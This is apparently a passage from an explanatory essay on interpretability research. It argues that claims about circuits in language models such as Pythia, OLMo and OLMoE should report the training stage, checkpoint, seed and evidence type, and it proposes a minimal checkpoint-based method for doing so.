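| A head begins to attend strongly to the previous token | Pythia, 14–410 million parameters | 36 | Steps 512–2,000 (1–4 billion) |

The timings for the two-layer model come from its main run, and the other seeds support the order of the stages more firmly than the exact steps. The fall below chance on the IOI task could be another entry for Pythia 160M, since it recurred in nine repeat runs. All these timings are for the batch sizes and context lengths of the original runs.

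The table needs a different kind of entry for particular abilities, because a single point in training would be misleading. For the repeating sequence of numbers, it could give the range of points at which each size of Pythia learns the sequence and the share of seeds that ever learn it. For the smallest models, even "before" and "after" may not apply.

The table should leave out attention head numbers, which change from seed to seed. It also shouldn't list which of two rules a model uses when both give the right answer throughout training. Late stages are uncertain even in the two-layer model, and there are no comparable sets of runs with different seeds for mid-training and post-training.

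Van der Wal and colleagues found that training was largely stable across the PolyPythias runs, with some exceptions, but the largest of those models has only 410 million parameters. For the larger Pythia models and for OLMo, the dates in earlier sections mostly come from one run of each model, so a table could list them only as provisional. Early events would take the least compute to check. Training several copies of Pythia 1B to 5 billion tokens, with different seeds and the full run's learning-rate schedule, would cover the formation of induction heads. Each copy would take less than 2% of the compute used for the original run.

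## How to report a mechanism with its stage

A table of training stages is useful only if researchers say which stage their evidence comes from. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that most circuit studies examine one model, often at one checkpoint. Naomi Saphra, a coauthor, had already argued in two essays that such studies should cover training as well.

### Leftovers and stepping stones

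Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* compares the study of finished models with biology before Darwin. Europeans once believed that a nesting bird was glad to raise a cuckoo's chick. Biologists saw that the cuckoo was exploiting the bird only when they considered how the cuckoo had evolved.

A structure in a finished model may help the model do its task, or it may be left over from an earlier way of doing the task, like the human tailbone. It may also have been a step towards something else, or a side effect of training that never had a function. These cases can look alike at the last checkpoint.

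Saphra faced this problem when she and her coauthors fine-tuned text classifiers with many different seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalized differently. The clusters could have been different solutions, or one could have contained slower runs that would later join the other. Earlier checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, so the runs had reached different solutions.

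Ablation seems to offer a simpler way to find leftovers, since removing something useless should do no harm. Saphra's second essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, explains how an ablation in a finished model can mislead in both directions:

- **A leftover may seem necessary.** Suppose some heads form early and the model later finds a better method. By then, other components may have adjusted to the output of those heads, so removing them does damage even though the new method doesn't need them.
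- **A structure that mattered may seem useless.** It may have helped the model to reach its final solution and then dropped out, as webbing for gliding may have come before wings.

Songbirds provide a parallel to the first case. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a brain region that zebra finches use in singing. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts the song at once, but birds with permanent damage to it recover. The sudden change disturbs other circuits that normally receive the region's signals, so the immediate effect overstates how much the bird needs the region.

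The best evidence for leftovers in neural networks comes from image classifiers, some of whose neurons respond to only one class of image, such as cats. Researchers once thought these selective neurons were important to how the models work. According to Biderman and colleagues, later studies found that the neurons harm performance and traced them to early training. Saphra adds in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that the models improve if researchers prevent such neurons from developing.

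The former induction heads in Pythia 1B are a weaker example, because ablating them at the end of training correctly showed that they no longer helped with induction. A head in a language model could seem necessary only because other components have adjusted to it, but the essays give no confirmed case.

### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues want a theory that explains why training produces a behaviour. They propose three abilities as signs of progress towards one, each harder than the one before:

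1. **Predict.** Forecast a property of the model before the run finishes, and ideally before it starts.
2. **Intervene.** Notice during training that a run is heading somewhere undesirable, and redirect it.
3. **Design.** Choose a property in advance and construct a training procedure that reliably produces it.

Developers can already predict a model's loss from its size and training budget, but there are only isolated examples of predicting, intervening on or designing mechanisms. Researchers have used batch size and context length to estimate when induction heads will form. Chen and colleagues intervened by suppressing syntactic attention in BERT, though to test a hypothesis rather than to rescue a training run. Singh and colleagues came close to design when they used a mathematical model to find a change in the data that made in-context learning last.

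All three abilities depend on evidence tied to a stage of training, because nobody can redirect the formation of a mechanism without knowing roughly when it forms. But these abilities don't guarantee understanding. As Biderman and colleagues point out, someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or try training settings until one worked, without knowing why.

Saphra accepts that a finished model is enough to support some claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain kind of word or that some information is still accessible in the activations. She also accepts that establishing causes requires experiments, not just observing training. The evidence therefore has to fit the claim. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies this to induction heads. Ablating one in the final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not that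 the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop.

### Six things to state

A report that gives a mechanism with its stage of training would contain the six items below. They come from the checkpoint studies described in earlier sections and from biologists' habit of giving an embryo's stage along with the result.

| Item | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and seed | The exact model and version, and how many runs the researchers tested | Readers look for the same head in a run where another head does the job |
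| Phase | Main pretraining, mid-training, SFT and so on | "Step 8,000" or "the final checkpoint" can mean several things |
| Checkpoint | Tokens seen, and share of the phase completed | Readers can't match it to a checkpoint of another model |
| Neighbours | The nearest checkpoints tested on either side, and their results | A date looks more exact than it is |
| Level | Function, algorithm or components | Evidence that a function persists passes for evidence that the heads do |
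| Evidence | Presence, or causal use | A head that merely attends to a word seems to be doing a job |

Xu gives both the token count and the share of the run for every checkpoint. Similar token counts can be very different shares of a run. At 20 to 23 billion tokens, Pythia 1B has completed 7% of its run, OLMo 1B 0.8% and OLMoE 0.4%. Reporting both is useful because token counts suit early events and shares suit late ones.

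The last item may need more than a yes-or-no answer. Hu and colleagues distinguish whether a component matters from what it does, because several accounts of its function can explain the same drop in accuracy. Researchers who think a head copies names should therefore test a prediction that follows from copying, as Dahiya and Blondin did when they gave the copying heads another name to read.

A report of a mechanism needs to give the search settings as well as the training stage. Otherwise, a change of method between two checkpoints could be mistaken for a change in the model. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published methods. A tool then turned each circuit into a standard written claim. Pairs of combinations gave different claims 73.2% of the time, and 27.1% of the time when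 Mahale held the circuit's size fixed and left it out of the claim. GPT-2 small has only one public checkpoint, so none of this variation comes from training.

### No standard yet

No journal, conference or research group appears to require authors to state the training stage when they make claims about a mechanism. The closest existing rules are general. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers that leave out its checklist, which asks authors to match their claims to how far the results can be expected to generalize. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, has a checklist on ethics, social impact and reproducibility.

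Several proposals from 2026 are more specific:

- Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, ask authors to state how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties between equal scores, which random baseline they used and at what level they compared circuits. In one comparison, the ten leading heads of two checkpoints had an overlap of 0.67 when the program broke ties by the order of the heads, and 0.03 when it broke them at random. The list has no item for the stage of training.
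- Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers with causal claims to state the assumptions behind them, test at least one, and explain what would follow if they failed. They ask NeurIPS and two other conferences to add this to their checklists. None of their five requirements mentions the stage.
- Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose that researchers develop guidelines together on a shared platform. Their sample guidelines name checkpoint versions and seeds, but the paper offers these as material for discussion.

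Lin and Liu found no section on such assumptions in any of ten papers. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but the people who checked those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so that result is weak evidence about the main text.

Lan and colleagues cite a precedent in biology, a list of the minimum information that others need to interpret an experiment on gene activity. They want interpretability guidelines to be similarly short, but warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. A paper could report all six items above and still rely on a bad test.

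### One sentence, rewritten three times

"This head is an induction head in OLMoE" omits both the test and the stage of training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives "this head is an induction head" as an example of a claim that readers can't check. It recommends setting a numerical pass mark before the analysis, so that a failure can't be reported afterward as a weaker success. Xu's pass mark was 50 times the baseline attention. The rewritten versions below concern head 6.1, one of the heads that Xu tracked.

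With evidence from one checkpoint, the sentence becomes:

> After 20 billion tokens of pretraining (0.4% of the public OLMoE run), head 6.1 scored 156 on an attention test for induction, above the pass mark of 50.

A reader can infer that the head had the right attention pattern at that point, but not that the model used the head. The sentence also doesn't show when the head formed, because the first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens. Readers who took the original sentence to describe the finished model would be wrong, since the head's score at the end of pretraining is 1.

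The version with three checkpoints uses an invented middle score of 20 for the head at 419 billion tokens. The other two scores are Xu's.

> Head 6.1 passed the test at 20 billion tokens (156). It failed at 419 billion tokens (20), 8% of the way through pretraining, and at the end of pretraining, at 5.1 trillion tokens (1).

Now the reader can infer that the head lost the pattern sometime between 20 and 419 billion tokens. The head could have regained and lost it again between the last two checkpoints, though nothing suggests that it did. The head was still part of the induction mechanism after it lost the pattern, and attention scores alone can't establish that a head has left a mechanism.

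A series of checkpoints with ablations supports a fuller statement:

> Head 6.1 passed the induction test at 20 billion tokens. At that point, ablating it together with two other heads lowered accuracy on random sequences by 10.3 percentage points. By the end of pretraining, head 6.1 attended to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead. Ablating it alone at that stage lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, far more than ablating random heads in its layer.

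From this version, a reader can infer that head 6.1 still contributes to induction at the end of pretraining, but in a different role. The early ablation covers three heads, so a reader can't tell how much head 6.1 contributed on its own at 20 billion tokens. A reader also can't infer that the early pattern was a necessary step towards the later one, because only an intervention during training could show that.

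Xu expects different heads to drop out in other runs, so the claim that might generalize is the broader one that some early induction heads lose the pattern while others take it up. Xu also used random tokens throughout. A companion study found that the same heads perform induction on ordinary text in the finished OLMoE, but Xu did not repeat that check at earlier checkpoints.

An abstract doesn't need all these numbers. "During OLMoE's pretraining, head 6.1 moves from the last step of induction to an earlier one" is short and includes the stage, and the rest can go in a table.

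### Objections

Not every study has to include earlier checkpoints. A company that wants to know whether a released model relies on a certain head should test that model, and the head's history may not matter to it. But even if people use only the finished model, researchers need to say which model they tested, because "finished" could mean the end of pretraining or the end of RL, and developers often release updated versions. Testing only the finished model also isn't enough to support claims about why a mechanism exists or whether the next model will have it.

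How much work it takes to study many checkpoints depends on the test. Trott used a 2022 Mac laptop to measure attention in 36 Pythia models of at most 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints each. Xu found that each OLMoE checkpoint took about twice as many resources to analyse as one from the dense OLMo model, and so sampled fewer of them. Saphra says that an experiment on several checkpoints has "very little overhead", which is fair for attention scores but not for a circuit that someone works out by hand. When the analysis is demanding, a paper can reasonably test fewer checkpoints, but it can still easily state which ones it tested.

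Some researchers expect automated tools to make the question unnecessary, since anyone could search each new model for its circuits. Trott replies that researchers would still need terms to describe how the circuits of different models correspond. If these searches took few resources, researchers could also run them on more checkpoints, which would weaken the objection about resources.

**Closed models have no public checkpoints.** Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that give some access to a model's internals rarely share training checkpoints, and that access to more than one run of a large model is rarer still. Without checkpoints, outside researchers can't study a model's earlier stages, but they can still give its version and say that those stages are untested.

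Researchers who lack a closed model's checkpoints can also look for the same mechanism in open models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) tracks two kinds of induction head through the training of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which have public checkpoints. If a mechanism develops in the same way in several open families, it may well have done so in a closed model, but that is a guess. The objection applies less to a developer's own researchers, who may have access to the checkpoints.

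**Some algorithms are stable enough to generalize across training.** Tigges and colleagues found good evidence of this for the IOI task, and Hu and colleagues cite such results to argue that algorithms are often more stable than the components that carry them out. A broad claim about an algorithm can therefore be reasonable even when the same claim about an attention head would not be. But the IOI evidence depends on tests of many checkpoints, all from after the circuit had formed, and in the Omniglot experiments the algorithm changed. Stability therefore has to be shown for each task, and a report that shows it can make a claim about a longer stretch of training.

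**Stage labels make boundaries look sharper than they are**, so researchers should date a change by the checkpoints on either side of it. Xu calls the spread of attention sinks in OLMo 1B a sharp transition, but the checkpoints before and after it are 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's pretraining. As Xu acknowledges, the change could have been sudden or gradual within that gap. A report should therefore say it happened "between 117 and 264 billion tokens" rather than "at 264 billion tokens". If a score rises slowly, the report should also give the threshold for counting the mechanism as present, because a different threshold would move the date.

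### The smallest useful check

A group that can study only two checkpoints in detail should choose the one its claim is about, usually the last, and one from soon after the model first performs the task well. The group can find the second by testing the model's answers at many checkpoints, without analyzing its internals. A circuit found at an earlier checkpoint, when the model's answers are still no better than chance, would be meaningless.

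The group should search all the heads at both checkpoints with the same settings, and repeat one search to see how much the results vary by chance. If the searches find different heads at the two checkpoints, two ablations will help explain the difference. The group should compare each ablation with one of random heads from the same layers.

| Heads to ablate | Where | What it means if they matter more than random heads |
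|---|---|---|
| Those found only early | Late checkpoint | They still contribute, although they no longer pass the test |
| Those found only late | Early checkpoint | They already contributed before they passed it |

In Xu's ablations, the heads found only early in training still mattered at the end in OLMoE but not in Pythia 1B. The attention scores alone had not shown this difference.

The group of prompts should also include some on which rival algorithms give different answers, such as IOI sentences with the two names in either order. If different heads matter at the two checkpoints but the answers to these prompts follow the same pattern, turnover is more likely than replacement.

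If the first two checkpoints give different results, a third should go between them to narrow down when the change happened. Many changes happen early, so the geometric mean of the two token counts is a better choice than the halfway point. For OLMoE, the geometric mean is √(20 × 5,117), or about 320 billion tokens, while the halfway point is about 2.6 trillion. If the first two results agree, a checkpoint between them can reveal a temporary change, though agreement at all three wouldn't rule one out. If the claim is about a chatbot and both checkpoints come from pretraining, the third should be the tuned model.

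If a developer releases only the final weights, researchers can still make an untrained copy by giving the same design new random weights. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to affect the answer, have produced plausible interpretations of untrained networks. An untrained copy can't show when a mechanism formed, but if the test used on the trained model also finds the supposed mechanism in the copy, the test is not detecting something the model learned.
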